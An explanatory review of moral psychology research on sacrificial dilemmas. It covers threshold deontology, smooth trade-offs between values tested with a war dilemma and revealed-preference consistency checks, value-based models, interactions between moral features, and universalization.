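According to Alexander, threshold deontologists treat the people they sacrifice as "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached. Johnson replies that the ban on sacrificing people still applies at that point, even though one may break it. In her example, Janik kills a bystander to save 10,001 people, while a rich woman named Claudia saves 10,000 by giving a million dollars to charity. Both acts save 10,000 lives on balance, and both are right. Yet we would admire Claudia for acting proudly and without hesitation, and would worry about Janik's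 character if he acted that way. Johnson thinks Janik should feel a kind of remorse even though he did nothing wrong.

In the third experiment of Nichols and Mallon's *Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (2006), ordinary people made a similar distinction between whether an action broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong, all things considered. Ryazanov and colleagues cite this work as an example of research on killing one person to avert a catastrophe. If people thought the rule stopped applying when the stakes were high, they would have no reason to say that a permissible act broke it. In the other two experiments, people still judged the two types of trolley case differently in versions with little emotional force. Nichols and Mallon concluded that rules contribute to these judgments alongside emotions and the weighing of costs and benefits.

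On the two-system account, approving a sacrifice takes deliberate effort. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, tested whether people need that effort to overcome the prohibition. In the first experiment, participants judged dilemmas with different ratios of people killed to people saved, under high or low mental load. In the other two, they answered at their own pace or under time pressure. More people approved when more lives were at stake, and approval could become effortless when the ratio was good enough, such as killing 1 to save 500.

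Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of these dilemmas everyone would die if nobody acted, including the person whose death would save the rest. Killing that person only brings the death forward slightly. Someone can approve of this killing and still accept a ban on killing people who would otherwise live, so the experiments are weak evidence that such a ban gives way when enough lives are at stake. The first study by Ryazanov and colleagues is a better test because Harry's bystander would survive if Harry did nothing.

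### The difference one life makes

The best-known objection to threshold deontology is that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is permissible to torture one innocent person to save 1,000 others, why not to save 999? Alexander adds a case in which the rule seems to have a perverse result. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and a bomb threatens 999 people. Nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But if someone drags one more person into the danger zone, it becomes permissible to kill the innocent person and save everyone else.

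Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, turned the objection into a formal puzzle. Terrorists threaten to kill some hostages unless you murder someone. With one hostage the murder is wrong, and with 400, most threshold deontologists would say, it is right. They then seem to have to accept four claims:

1. There is some number of hostages at which the murder becomes right.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
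3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

The four claims are inconsistent. Ellis thinks the second is true because the two considerations have no common scale. Murder is supposed to be wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, so nothing about its wrongness indicates how many lives would outweigh it. He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about when that is justified, but they can compare the risks because the speed limit and the trip are both meant to protect people from death and injury.

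This is a serious criticism of a moral theory, but it doesn't count against the claim that people's judgments have thresholds, because people can follow a rule without being able to justify its cut-off. Alexander's case is more useful for describing people because it leads to a prediction. Someone whose verdict depended only on the number of people in danger would have to accept that adding a victim makes the killing permissible. If most people reject this, their judgments must also depend on another feature, such as how the victims came to be in danger.

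### Vague and sliding thresholds

A popular reply is that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, killing one person might be clearly wrong if it saves 2 others, clearly right if it saves a million, and not clearly either for numbers in between. Saving one more person would then never change the act from forbidden to permitted.

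Ellis accepts that wrongness may fade gradually but denies that this removes the arbitrariness. Red shades into orange without a sharp line, and people still agree roughly where on the spectrum the change happens. But in the hostage case, a threshold deontologist has no more reason to put the vague zone between 50 and 60 than between 7 and 20. Ellis argues that even if everyone agreed on a range, that would not settle the moral question, because people must be able to criticise their own group's morality.

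Agreement on a range for the threshold would be enough to describe people's judgments. But a vague threshold is even harder to tell apart from a steep, smooth trade-off, since both predict mixed answers across a range of numbers.

Another reply is that the threshold depends on which wrong is being justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *sliding scale* version and gives the example of stepping on a snail, which takes much less to justify than stepping on a baby. The philosopher Samantha Brennan likewise thinks it takes less to justify punching someone in the nose than killing them. The rule *n ≥ T(m)* is also a sliding scale, because its threshold is higher when the death is a means. A threshold can also apply to the harm itself, as when taking fish from a shared lake is fine until the stock starts to collapse.

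The studies by Ryazanov and colleagues contain a hint of this. At the same ratio of 2, about half of participants favored Harry's plan, which requires the bystanders' deaths, but nearly 80% favored Bob's rocket, which causes deaths only as a side effect. As Ryazanov and colleagues point out, the rocket story is also more concrete, and earlier research found that people are more willing to act in concrete cases. The two stories differ in both ways, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the gap.

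Threshold deontologists can also use a sliding scale to answer the charge that they add thresholds only to escape counterexamples. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a reply to Alexander, proposes that the more stringent obligation takes precedence on both sides of the threshold. Below it, the duty not to kill is more stringent than the duty to save lives, and above it, the duty to save lives is more stringent. The threshold is then just the point at which the two duties are equally stringent.

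But this makes the view look a lot like ordinary weighing. Under the ratio version, an act is permissible if *S* is at least *T* times *K*. Someone who tried to minimise deaths but counted each death the agent caused as *T* deaths would reach the same verdicts. Nelkin and colleagues argue that their results rule out a related theory, on which killings are worse than other deaths no matter who commits them. The people in Harry's story would die at the hands of terrorists, so on that theory one killing to prevent two or more would always be an improvement. Their argument does not rule out a person who gives extra weight only to killings the agent commits, and no set of verdicts about *S* and *K* could distinguish that person from someone with a ratio threshold.

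## The view that moral values are traded off smoothly

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) argue that people often feel it is right to compromise between conflicting moral values. In their example, a forager comes home with too few fish to feed his children and his sick brother. His neighbor has given him less than he asked for and is saving her ten remaining fish for her grandchildren. Stealing three of them might help the brother a good deal without hurting the neighbor much. A ban on stealing would rule this out, and a duty to feed one's family doesn't determine how many fish he should take.

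Guzmán and colleagues think that our ancestors often faced conflicts like this one, and that those who could strike a balance did better than those who gave up one value entirely. Natural selection would then have favored a mental system for weighing values. They propose that this system first assigns a level of rightness to every outcome the person can imagine, which they call a *rightness function*. It then works out which outcomes are available and picks the one with the highest level. Their experiment tests whether people's judgments have the pattern that such a system would produce, but not how the system evolved.

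Testing for a smooth trade-off between moral values requires a dilemma with intermediate options. The footbridge and switch dilemmas are no use for this because the only options are to act or not to act.

### Bombing some of the cities

In the war dilemma, country A is certain to defeat country B but has to decide how. If it uses only conventional weapons, millions of soldiers will die, about half from each side. If it bombs B's cities, it will kill civilians, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A does no bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save them all. Participants picked the option that felt morally right from five combinations of deaths, such as 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers.

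The participants were 1,745 American adults, who each judged 21 scenarios under two descriptions of the war. The scenarios put between 2 and 7 million soldiers at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so killing the most civilians always led to the fewest deaths overall. Fifteen of the scenarios had at least one intermediate option. In the baseline description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. Everyone judged this description and one of two others, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

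| Answers across the 21 scenarios | Civilians supported the war | Baseline | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one compromise | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Always spared every civilian | 9% | 14% | 36% |
| Always saved every soldier | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| Switched between the two extremes | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Overall, 71% of participants compromised under at least one description. Those who did chose an intermediate option 58% of the time when there was one, and 85% of them did so at least three times. Compromises would be rare slips if the mind treated the ban on harm as non-negotiable, as Cushman and Greene had hypothesized, but they were common.

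A lexical rule against killing civilians can explain only the participants who spared every civilian (14% in the baseline version). A simple threshold rule can explain those who switched between extremes. It may also explain some of the compromises, because a threshold only determines when one may break a prohibition. Someone who thinks the threshold has been passed could still want to kill fewer civilians than it would take to save the most lives.

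### Two choices that contradict each other

Compromises alone don't prove that people weigh anything, since someone who answered at random would also compromise often. Guzmán and colleagues therefore checked whether each person's answers were consistent, using a test from economics called the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). The idea is that a choice reveals a ranking. If some of a person's choices reveal that option A is at least as good as option B, no others may reveal that B is better than A. Two of the 21 scenarios are enough to produce a violation:

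1. In the first, 5 million soldiers are at risk, and killing 4 million civilians would save them all. Anna chooses to do this. She could instead have spared 1 million of the civilians and saved 3 million soldiers. Her choice reveals that saving 5 million soldiers and no civilians is at least as right as saving 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians.
2. In the second, 6 million soldiers are at risk, and killing 2 million civilians would save them all. This time Anna spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers. She has revealed that this is at least as right as saving 6 million soldiers and no civilians.
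3. Saving 6 million soldiers is better than saving 5 million if no civilians survive either way. So Anna's second choice implies that saving 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians is better than saving 5 million soldiers and no civilians, which contradicts her first choice.

Anna sacrificed every civilian when each death saved 1.25 soldiers, but not when each death saved three. Contradictions can also involve longer chains of choices, and a person can commit up to 152 violations in the 21 scenarios. The table compares several kinds of simulated answers with participants' answers to the baseline version.

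| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: respond to incentives only | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent except for one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: extreme answers plus random compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |

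In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations, compared with at most 1% of the simulated people who only responded to incentives. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because Guzmán and colleagues built each simulated person by drawing a separate participant's answer for every scenario. Anyone who steadily leaned towards civilians or soldiers would be more consistent than these simulated people.

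The last row is a harder standard. Its simulated people give consistent extreme answers, except that some of these answers are replaced with random compromises. Consistency is hardest for someone who compromises six or seven times, because random answers then produce a median of 63 violations. Among participants with that many compromises, 90% had seven or fewer violations, compared with 27% of the simulated people, so the participants' compromises were clearly not random.

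### The rightness function

Guzmán and colleagues fitted a rightness function to the average answers. Let *c* be the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved:

*v = α^(1/σ) · c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · s^((σ−1)/σ)*

The weight *α* is the importance of civilians relative to soldiers. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, controls how strongly the best choice responds to a change in the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed. In the baseline version, the estimates were 0.61 for *α* and 1.99 for *σ*. Rounding *σ* to 2 turns the powers into square roots:

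*v = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)*

This function ranks the four options as follows in a scenario where 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves two soldiers. Lives are in millions.

| Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Rightness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 |

Both compromises score higher than either extreme. The square roots make the first million lives in either group count for more than the last, so saving some people from each group is better. If the function were a weighted sum of lives, an extreme option would always be best, except in a tie.

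One can also work out the best split when every combination is available. Let *r* be the number of soldiers saved per civilian killed, and *p* the share of soldiers the person saves.

1. Sparing one more civilian costs *r* soldiers. At the best split, the gain in rightness from the civilian equals the loss from the soldiers, so *√(α/c) = r·√((1−α)/s)*.
2. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives *s/c = r²(1−α)/α*.
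3. Saving a share *p* of the soldiers spares a share 1 − *p* of the civilians. Since there are *r* times as many soldiers as civilians at stake, *s/c = r·p/(1−p)*.
4. Combining the last two equations gives *p/(1−p) = r(1−α)/α*.

With *α* = 0.61, the right-hand side is 1.28 when each civilian death saves two soldiers, and the recommended share of soldiers to save is about 56%. When each civilian death saves seven soldiers, the right-hand side is 4.48 and the recommended share is about 82%.

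The formula contains the ratio *r* but not the total number of people at risk. Participants likewise saved about the same share of soldiers at a given ratio whether the war threatened 4 million or 6 million. This fits the finding of Ryazanov and colleagues that approval depends much more on the ratio of lives saved to lives taken than on the difference.

The weight on civilians was 0.49 when they had supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. At two soldiers per civilian, this difference lowers the recommended share of soldiers saved from about two thirds to about one third. The trade-off is smooth within each description of the war, but the weight on civilians depends on who had consented to the war or to fighting in it.

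The fitted function explains over 99% of the variation in the 63 average answers. But averages can change smoothly even when individuals' answers don't, and 31% of participants in the baseline version gave the same extreme answer every time. Evidence about whether individuals trade values off smoothly has to come from their compromises and their consistency.

### Simple rules that pass the test

Someone who gives the same extreme answer 21 times can't violate GARP. Of the 1,745 participants, 367 did this under both descriptions. Guzmán and colleagues mention that an earlier study could not use economists as a control group because many of them had picked the same extreme option every time to avoid embarrassing violations.

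These participants don't help to distinguish a lexical rule from a trade-off. A person following a lexical rule might spare as many civilians as possible and consider soldiers only to break ties. That person would answer the war dilemma the same way as someone who gives soldiers no weight at all.

GARP also assumes that rightness is continuous, which a lexical order is not. It further assumes that saving more people is always better, and that each further civilian death takes at least as many soldiers to justify as the one before. Passing the test does not confirm continuity, because the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some continuous function fits any finite series of choices that passes such a test. People who follow a lexical rule can therefore pass too.

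People with a ratio threshold can also pass, because a weighted sum of lives gives the same verdicts. Suppose each of the *c* civilians spared adds *α* to an option's value and each of the *s* soldiers saved adds 1 − *α*, so that *v = αc + (1−α)s*. Sparing every civilian is then best until *r*, the number of soldiers that each civilian death saves, passes *α/(1−α)*, and beyond that point it is best to save every soldier. For *α* = 0.8, that threshold is 4.

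The remaining people compromised. An inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP, although Guzmán and colleagues claim that none can. Suppose Ben always takes the middle option, and if there are two in the middle, takes the one that saves more soldiers. Applying this rule to all 21 scenarios gives 15 compromises and no GARP violations. Ben pays no attention to how many soldiers each death saves. His choices satisfy GARP because going halfway also happens to maximise *c* × *s*, so a rightness function fits them even though he never used one.

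Most participants were not like Ben. On average, they saved a larger share of soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. In the six scenarios with only two options, more people chose to save the soldiers as the ratio rose. Together, consistency and sensitivity to the ratio are good evidence that a smooth trade-off describes many people's judgments in this dilemma. They are weaker evidence for a mental system that computes and maximises rightness, because several simple habits could produce much the same answers.

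The result also depends on whether outcomes are measured in deaths or in lives saved. Participants saw numbers of deaths, but the analysis counts lives saved relative to the worst outcome in each scenario. Sparing 1 million civilians means killing 3 million in Anna's first scenario and 1 million in her second. If Anna thinks in terms of deaths, these are different outcomes and her two choices don't conflict. The high pass rate therefore shows consistency about lives saved, but not necessarily about deaths.

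### Greene's reply

Joshua Greene, who developed the two-system account, answered the war study in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023). The letter's full title states its main point, that the theory leaves room for compromises. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he also argued that the theory allows people to respond to incentives. He cited a 2014 study of how the brain combines an aversion to harm with an assessment of the overall benefit.

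Cosmides and colleagues object that this doesn't fit Greene's earlier account, in which he contrasted the alarm with emotions that work like a currency and can be weighed against other values. They add that the 2014 study covered only all-or-nothing acts, so its model doesn't specify how many civilians should die. Their main complaint is that Greene did not address consistency. In their view, no version of the two-system account can explain compromises that satisfy GARP, because none includes a process for finding the best option.

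They also doubt that deliberate reasoning could keep the answers consistent. The 21 scenarios involve 29 different outcomes, and someone who checked each new answer against all the earlier ones might have to keep track of 435 comparisons. That is a good argument against checking case by case. But "no version" is too strong, because Ben doesn't need to remember any earlier answers, and neither does a person who has settled on a rough exchange rate between soldiers and civilians.

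The two sides are closer on the shape of the judgment function than the exchange suggests. If the two-system account allows compromises, it no longer predicts that people will treat the ban on harm as absolute. The two sides still disagree about whether one system does the weighing or two systems contribute to it.

### When the size of a group barely counts

Psychological Value Theory, developed by the psychologist Dale Cohen and others, also treats moral judgment as weighing, but gives numbers a much smaller role. On this theory, as *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) describes it, people facing a dilemma try to save whatever they value most, just as they would when choosing between goods. Their sense of each option's value varies from moment to moment, and they compare the options repeatedly until the evidence for one is strong enough. Decisions are therefore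 slower and less predictable when the values are closer together.

The theory explains the gap between switch and footbridge as a head start for doing nothing. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each comparison favors saving the five with a probability of 0.6, and the person decides when one option is five comparisons ahead. They will save the five 88% of the time. If the thought of pushing someone gives inaction a head start of three comparisons, that falls to 57%. The drop is about as large as the one Awad and colleagues found between switch and footbridge. This explanation requires no rule against pushing, and stronger evidence can make up for the head start. If each comparison favors saving the five with a probability of 0.7, the person acts 82% of the time even with the head start.

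Quinlan and Cohen report that the theory accounts for over 90% of the variation in choices and response times across several experiments and cultures. That is a strong record for a model of moral judgment, and few rival theories predict response times at all. However, their study of trolley problem variants, *Why Moral Judgments Change*, was not preregistered. And if researchers estimate the head start from the same answers it is supposed to explain, the model describes the footbridge effect but does not predict it.

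Cohen, Cromley and Freda (2021) found in *Psychological value theory* that the perceived value of human lives depends heavily on who the people are and only minimally on how many there are. This seems at first to contradict the studies in which approval rose with the ratio of lives saved to lives taken.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if the value of a group grows with the logarithm of its size. The difference in value between saving *S* people and losing *K* people is then:

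*log S − log K = log(S/K)*

This depends only on the ratio. A logarithm has diminishing returns, so a large increase in a group's size changes the group's value only a little. Psychologists have found such diminishing sensitivity in many areas. *Compassion Fade*, an article on donations to children in need, traces it to prospect theory, a model of decision-making in which a gain of two is worth less than twice a gain of one.

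A logarithm fits the pattern, but the strength of the effect varies between studies. In Xiao, Wu and colleagues' *Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* (2015), male Chinese students rated their willingness to act, or to recommend acting, on a six-point scale. Raising the number of lives saved from 5 to 15 clearly increased the average rating, by about 0.6 points in the switch case and 0.9 in the footbridge case. The way of saving them had a much larger effect, with a gap of 2.5 points between the two cases when five lives were at stake.

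Numbers seem to matter more in the war dilemma, where increasing the ratio from two soldiers per civilian to seven raised the recommended share of soldiers saved by 26 percentage points. In Harry's case, increasing the ratio from 2 to 100 raised approval by 32 points. These percentages measure different things, but the studies' designs may explain part of the difference. People in the war study judged 21 scenarios in a row that differed only in their numbers, which makes the numbers hard to ignore, while Ryazanov and colleagues showed each person a single case.

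### Saving lives and improving them

An experiment in Engelmann and Waldmann's *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects* varied how many individuals an act helped and how much each of them gained. In the scenario, a prime minister redirects a river to help one tribe, knowing that the 10 members of another tribe will die of thirst. For some participants, the first tribe would have died without the water. For others, it was doing fine and the water improved its members' health and lifespan. The number helped was 1, 5, 20 or 100. Other versions replaced the people with animals or plants. The analysis included 432 participants, who rated how justified the act was from 1 to 10.

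People found the act more justified when it helped more individuals, but the difference between saving and improving mattered far more, accounting for about 25% of the variation in ratings, compared with 6% for the number helped. Among the acts that saved lives, saving one was rated significantly less justified than saving 20 or 100, and no other difference between the numbers was statistically significant. Engelmann and Waldmann conclude that justification is a matter of degree. The results also suggest that each additional individual helped soon adds little to the justification.

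To explain the difference between saving and improving, they assign values to states rather than to people. If *V* is the value someone places on a group being in a given state, then:

*value of saving = [V(healthy) − V(critical)] + [V(critical) − V(dead)]*

*value of improving = V(improved) − V(healthy)*

*How to weigh lives* (Engelmann and Waldmann, 2022) presents a computational model for judging acts with several outcomes. In this model, the value of saving a person from death is *V*(healthy) − *V*(dead), which is usually much larger than the value of slightly improving a person's life. The model adds the benefits of an act to the negative value of any deaths to get a total for the whole act. It can therefore explain why it seems wrong to let ten people die so that a hundred can live a little better, without a rule that treats killing as a special case. A second experiment, in which other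 people rated the states, gave the model initial support.

All these models let people trade one value against another, but they don't all imply that enough lives can justify any harm. If a group's value grows with the logarithm of its size, a large enough group will outweigh any fixed penalty for killing, but if the value levels off, like the *n*/(*n* + 1) in the earlier utility function without a price, even a very large group may not. Experiments with 5, 15 or 100 lives can't settle whether a smooth trade-off leaves room for an absolute ban, because that depends on how people value very large groups.

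## The view that each feature's weight depends on the others

In the war dilemma, civilians counted for more when the soldiers had volunteered than when they were conscripts. Volunteering changes how much the lives on each side count, rather than being a benefit or harm that one could add to a score. On the view that weights depend on context, many moral features work like this, so one can't say how much a feature matters without knowing which others are present.

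### Smith, Jones and the additive assumption

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. In 1975, James Rachels used such a pair to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, other features must make them worse.

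Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejected this inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* presents it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Rachels's conclusion follows only if a feature that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ in that feature alone.
2. This in turn assumes that features add up. The moral status of an act would have to be the sum of the separate effects of its features, with killing subtracting the same amount everywhere. Kagan calls this the *additive assumption*.
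3. Other pairs point the opposite way. Suppose rescuers are hurrying to save five people. It seems fine to leave one other person to drown on the way, but not to drive over someone who is trapped on the road. If Rachels's reasoning were valid, this pair would prove that killing is in itself worse than letting die, which contradicts the first result.
4. There is also no obvious reason why features should combine by addition and not, say, by multiplication.

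Multiplication would let a feature matter a lot in some cases and not at all in others. Suppose the wrongness of an act is the harm to the victim, times 2 if the agent kills instead of letting die, times a number for how much protection the victim is entitled to. If someone trying to murder you is entitled to no protection, killing him scores zero, just like letting him die. Self-defense does seem to work a bit like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on self-defense points out that the greater good can't explain why you may kill the attacker, because killing him doesn't save more lives. By contrast, people you harm as the lesser evil keep their right not to be killed, and many think you owe them compensation.

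Smith and Jones may be equally bad simply because both set out to murder a child. That may already make their behavior about as bad as it can be, so killing can't make it worse. Either way, the pair is poor evidence about killing in general. Psychologists face the same problem whenever they measure a feature's effect in one story and assume it is the same everywhere.

### Reasons that change sides

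The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. He calls this *holism about reasons*. For example, people's enjoyment of an event usually counts in its favor, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public execution seems to make it worse, so enjoyment doesn't seem to have a fixed weight.

Sometimes it matters how a feature came about. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Derek Parfit's example of a group of people who live well, to which we add others whose lives are worth living but less good. Parfit called the resulting inequality a bad feature but denied that it makes the outcome worse than before, because it comes from merely adding people. The same inequality would be easier to object to if some of the original people had become worse off.

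A defender of fixed weights can reply by describing the features more finely. Innocent enjoyment gets a positive weight and cruel enjoyment a negative one, and the sum works again. One can do this with any interaction. Let *m* be 1 when the death is a means, as before, and let *f* be 1 when the agent uses personal force. Their product, *m·f*, is then a third feature that is 1 only when both are present:

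*s = a·log₂(n) − b − c·m − d·f − g·m·f*

All the weights are fixed, but using a death as a means lowers the score by *c* points without personal force and by *c + g* points with it.

In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) responds to the suspicion that the dispute is just "bookkeeping" by arguing that additivity is a substantive claim only about parts that can exist independently. A knife and a fork can exist separately, so it is meaningful to say that together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values. But nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red, and features of acts seem more like redness, because no act is a killing and nothing else.

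A learner has to find a separate weight for each combined feature. If every case needed its own combined feature, past verdicts would not help the learner judge new cases. Some critics of Dancy therefore argue that people could not learn morality at all unless the changes in weight followed a pattern.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Researchers test for interactions in people's judgments by comparing a feature's effect in two settings. The result can depend on the scale they use. Suppose a feature raises approval from 50% to 73% in one dilemma and from 73% to 88% in another. Measured in percentage points, the increases are 23 and 15, so the feature seems to matter more in the first dilemma.

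In odds, the increases are the same. An approval rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 73% means 2.7 to 1, and 88% means 7.4 to 1, so each step multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, goes from 0 to 1 to 2:

*log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))*

This formula inverts the logistic link, so it recovers the score *s* from the probability. An additive model in which the feature always adds one point to the score predicts both increases exactly. The interaction is *removable* because it appears in percentages but not in log-odds. An interaction can also appear only in log-odds. For example, increases from 50% to 60% and from 85% to 95% are equal in percentage points, but they are 0.4 and 1.2 in log-odds.

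Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the answers in the same order. If a feature raises approval in one setting and lowers it in another, or has some effect in one and exactly none in the other, no stretching or squeezing of the scale can make the two effects equal. When an experiment combines two features with two levels each, every other interaction disappears on some scale, where the two features' effects add up.

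A removable interaction may still be real. Someone with good reason to think that scores turn into answers through the logistic link can treat an interaction in log-odds as real, but that conclusion depends on the assumption about the link as well as on the data.

### Does intention matter only when the agent pushes?

In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues tried to separate the effects of using a death as a means and using personal force, the two features that distinguish the footbridge case from the switch case. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) report in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* that Greene's team found that using a death as a means made an act less acceptable only if the agent also used personal force.

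Intention probably has some effect without personal force, even if Greene and colleagues did not detect one, because people accept the act less readily in loop than in switch and neither case involves personal force. If intention has no effect without personal force, no rescaling can remove the interaction between the two. The lack of an effect would also explain why people accept the act more readily in loop than in footbridge.

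Ludwig and colleagues tested the same two features together in other dilemmas, first with 88 people and then with 300. Each person judged ten dilemmas in which killing would lead to the better outcome, and the two features were combined the same way in all ten. The table gives the average share of dilemmas in which people said they would kill. The last column is calculated from these shares.

| Experiment | Personal force | Side effect | Means | Drop in log-odds |
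|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 people | no | 73% | 44% | 1.2 |
| 88 people | yes | 55% | 41% | 0.6 |
| 300 people | no | 78% | 56% | 1.0 |
| 300 people | yes | 66% | 41% | 1.0 |

The smaller experiment found a significant interaction, but in the opposite direction from Greene's, with intention mattering more when there was no personal force. In the larger one, the interaction disappeared, and the effects of the two features were almost perfectly additive in log-odds. Ludwig and colleagues think the earlier interaction was probably a false positive.

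This doesn't refute Greene and colleagues. They asked whether another person's act was acceptable, while Ludwig and colleagues asked people what they would do themselves. The two groups also defined personal force differently. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, report that Greene came to define it as force from the agent's own muscles, which excludes guns and levers. In one of Ludwig's "personal" dilemmas, a driver runs over an old woman, and in the "impersonal" version the driver hits a scaffold that collapses on her. Neither driver uses personal force in Greene's sense. Other researchers repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries and found the interaction in Western countries.

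### Four features at once

Christensen and colleagues looked for interactions more broadly. They rewrote 46 dilemmas from earlier research, in all of which the agent could kill someone to save a larger number. The dilemmas varied in four ways:

- whether the agent carries out the killing directly or only starts a process that leads to it
- whether the agent is among the people saved
- whether the victim would have died anyway
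- whether the death is a means or a side effect

Forty-three Spanish undergraduates answered every dilemma on a scale from 1 ("No, I don't do it") to 7 ("Yes, I do it"). Each of the four features changed the average rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Five of the six pairs of features also interacted. The exception was the agent's own survival and whether the victim would have died anyway. Three of the interactions involved intention.

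| Setting | Side effect | Means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent kills directly | 4.33 | 3.81 | −0.51 |
| Agent starts a process | 4.77 | 4.66 | −0.11 |
| Victim would otherwise live | 4.41 | 3.89 | −0.52 |
| Victim would die anyway | 4.69 | 4.58 | −0.11 |
| Only others are saved | 4.68 | 3.87 | −0.81 |
| Agent is also saved | 4.42 | 4.60 | +0.18 |

The first two rows resemble the result of Greene and colleagues, since intention mattered mainly when the agent killed directly. However, the first four rows could come from an additive score. In both pairs, the smaller difference is higher up the scale. Nobody knows how people space the numbers on such a scale, so a step from 4.6 to 4.7 may represent as large a change in someone's evaluation as one from 3.9 to 4.4.

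The reversal in the last two rows is the best candidate in the data for an interaction that no change of scale can remove. People were much less willing to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect when only others benefited, but slightly more willing when their own life was also at stake. The evidence that they were more willing in the second case is weak, because the p-value was 0.021 and the threshold after correction for multiple tests was 0.0125.

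The stories are another possible explanation. Only 18 of the 46 dilemmas involved a side effect, and these were spread over eight combinations of the other three features, so each combination had about two stories. One odd story could noticeably shift a combination's average. More participants would not solve this problem, because they would all be reading the same stories.

### If everyone felt free to do it

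In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied a feature that doesn't affect what actually happens, namely how many other people would like to do the same thing. In their main example, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. The hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will use it.

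In one version, the others have no interest in the hook, while in the other, all 19 would like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish. John's act has the same consequences in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second. The analysis covered 608 people and included similar stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. It left out almost 400 others who failed questions checking that they understood and accepted the details of the story.

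Levine and colleagues think that some people judge such acts by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which they call *universalization*. Asking what would happen if everyone actually did it would lead to the absurd conclusion that becoming a dentist is wrong, because society would collapse if everyone became one. Everyone can be free to become a dentist without this happening, because few people want to.

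Let *k* be the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and *U(k)* how well things would go if they all did. The probability that someone judges the act acceptable is then:

*P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ·(U(0) − U(k)) + β))*

The number *τ* sets how strongly the hypothetical outcome affects the verdict, and *β* is a general leaning towards yes or no. As an invented example, let *U* be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out, with *τ* = 2 and *β* = −1. The act then has a 73% chance of approval when few people are interested, and a 27% chance when so many are interested that the fish would die out.

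People might instead infer from the others' restraint that there is a norm against the hook. To test this, another experiment kept the restraint the same and varied whether widespread use of the hook would do harm. All the vacationers were interested in using it, but each had a personal commitment to traditional fishing. When widespread use would wipe out the fish, 51% of participants accepted John's use of the hook, compared with 93% when it would do no harm, a difference that a norm against the hook can't explain. A further experiment replaced John with a tour boat operator who would lose nothing if the fish died. Approval still fell from 71% to 42% when many fishermen were interested, so participants were not just considering whether widespread use would hurt the person using the hook.

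Both the number of interested people and the danger to the fish clearly matter, but these experiments don't establish that the two interact. None tested little interest combined with no danger. If the two effects added up in log-odds, approval in that case would be about 98%, barely distinguishable from the 93% with high interest.

In a later, more informative experiment, 350 people each judged John's act with six different numbers of interested people, from 0 to 19. For some participants the harm began above four users and became total at seven, and for others it began above ten and became total at thirteen. General freedom to use the hook would therefore be disastrous in one version and harmless in the other if eight people were interested, but the outcome would be the same in both if two or nineteen were. As the formula predicts, approval fell fastest around the range where harm went from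 none to total in each version. The main statistical test (p = 0.013) is less specific, because it checked jointly for an effect of that range's location and for an interaction.

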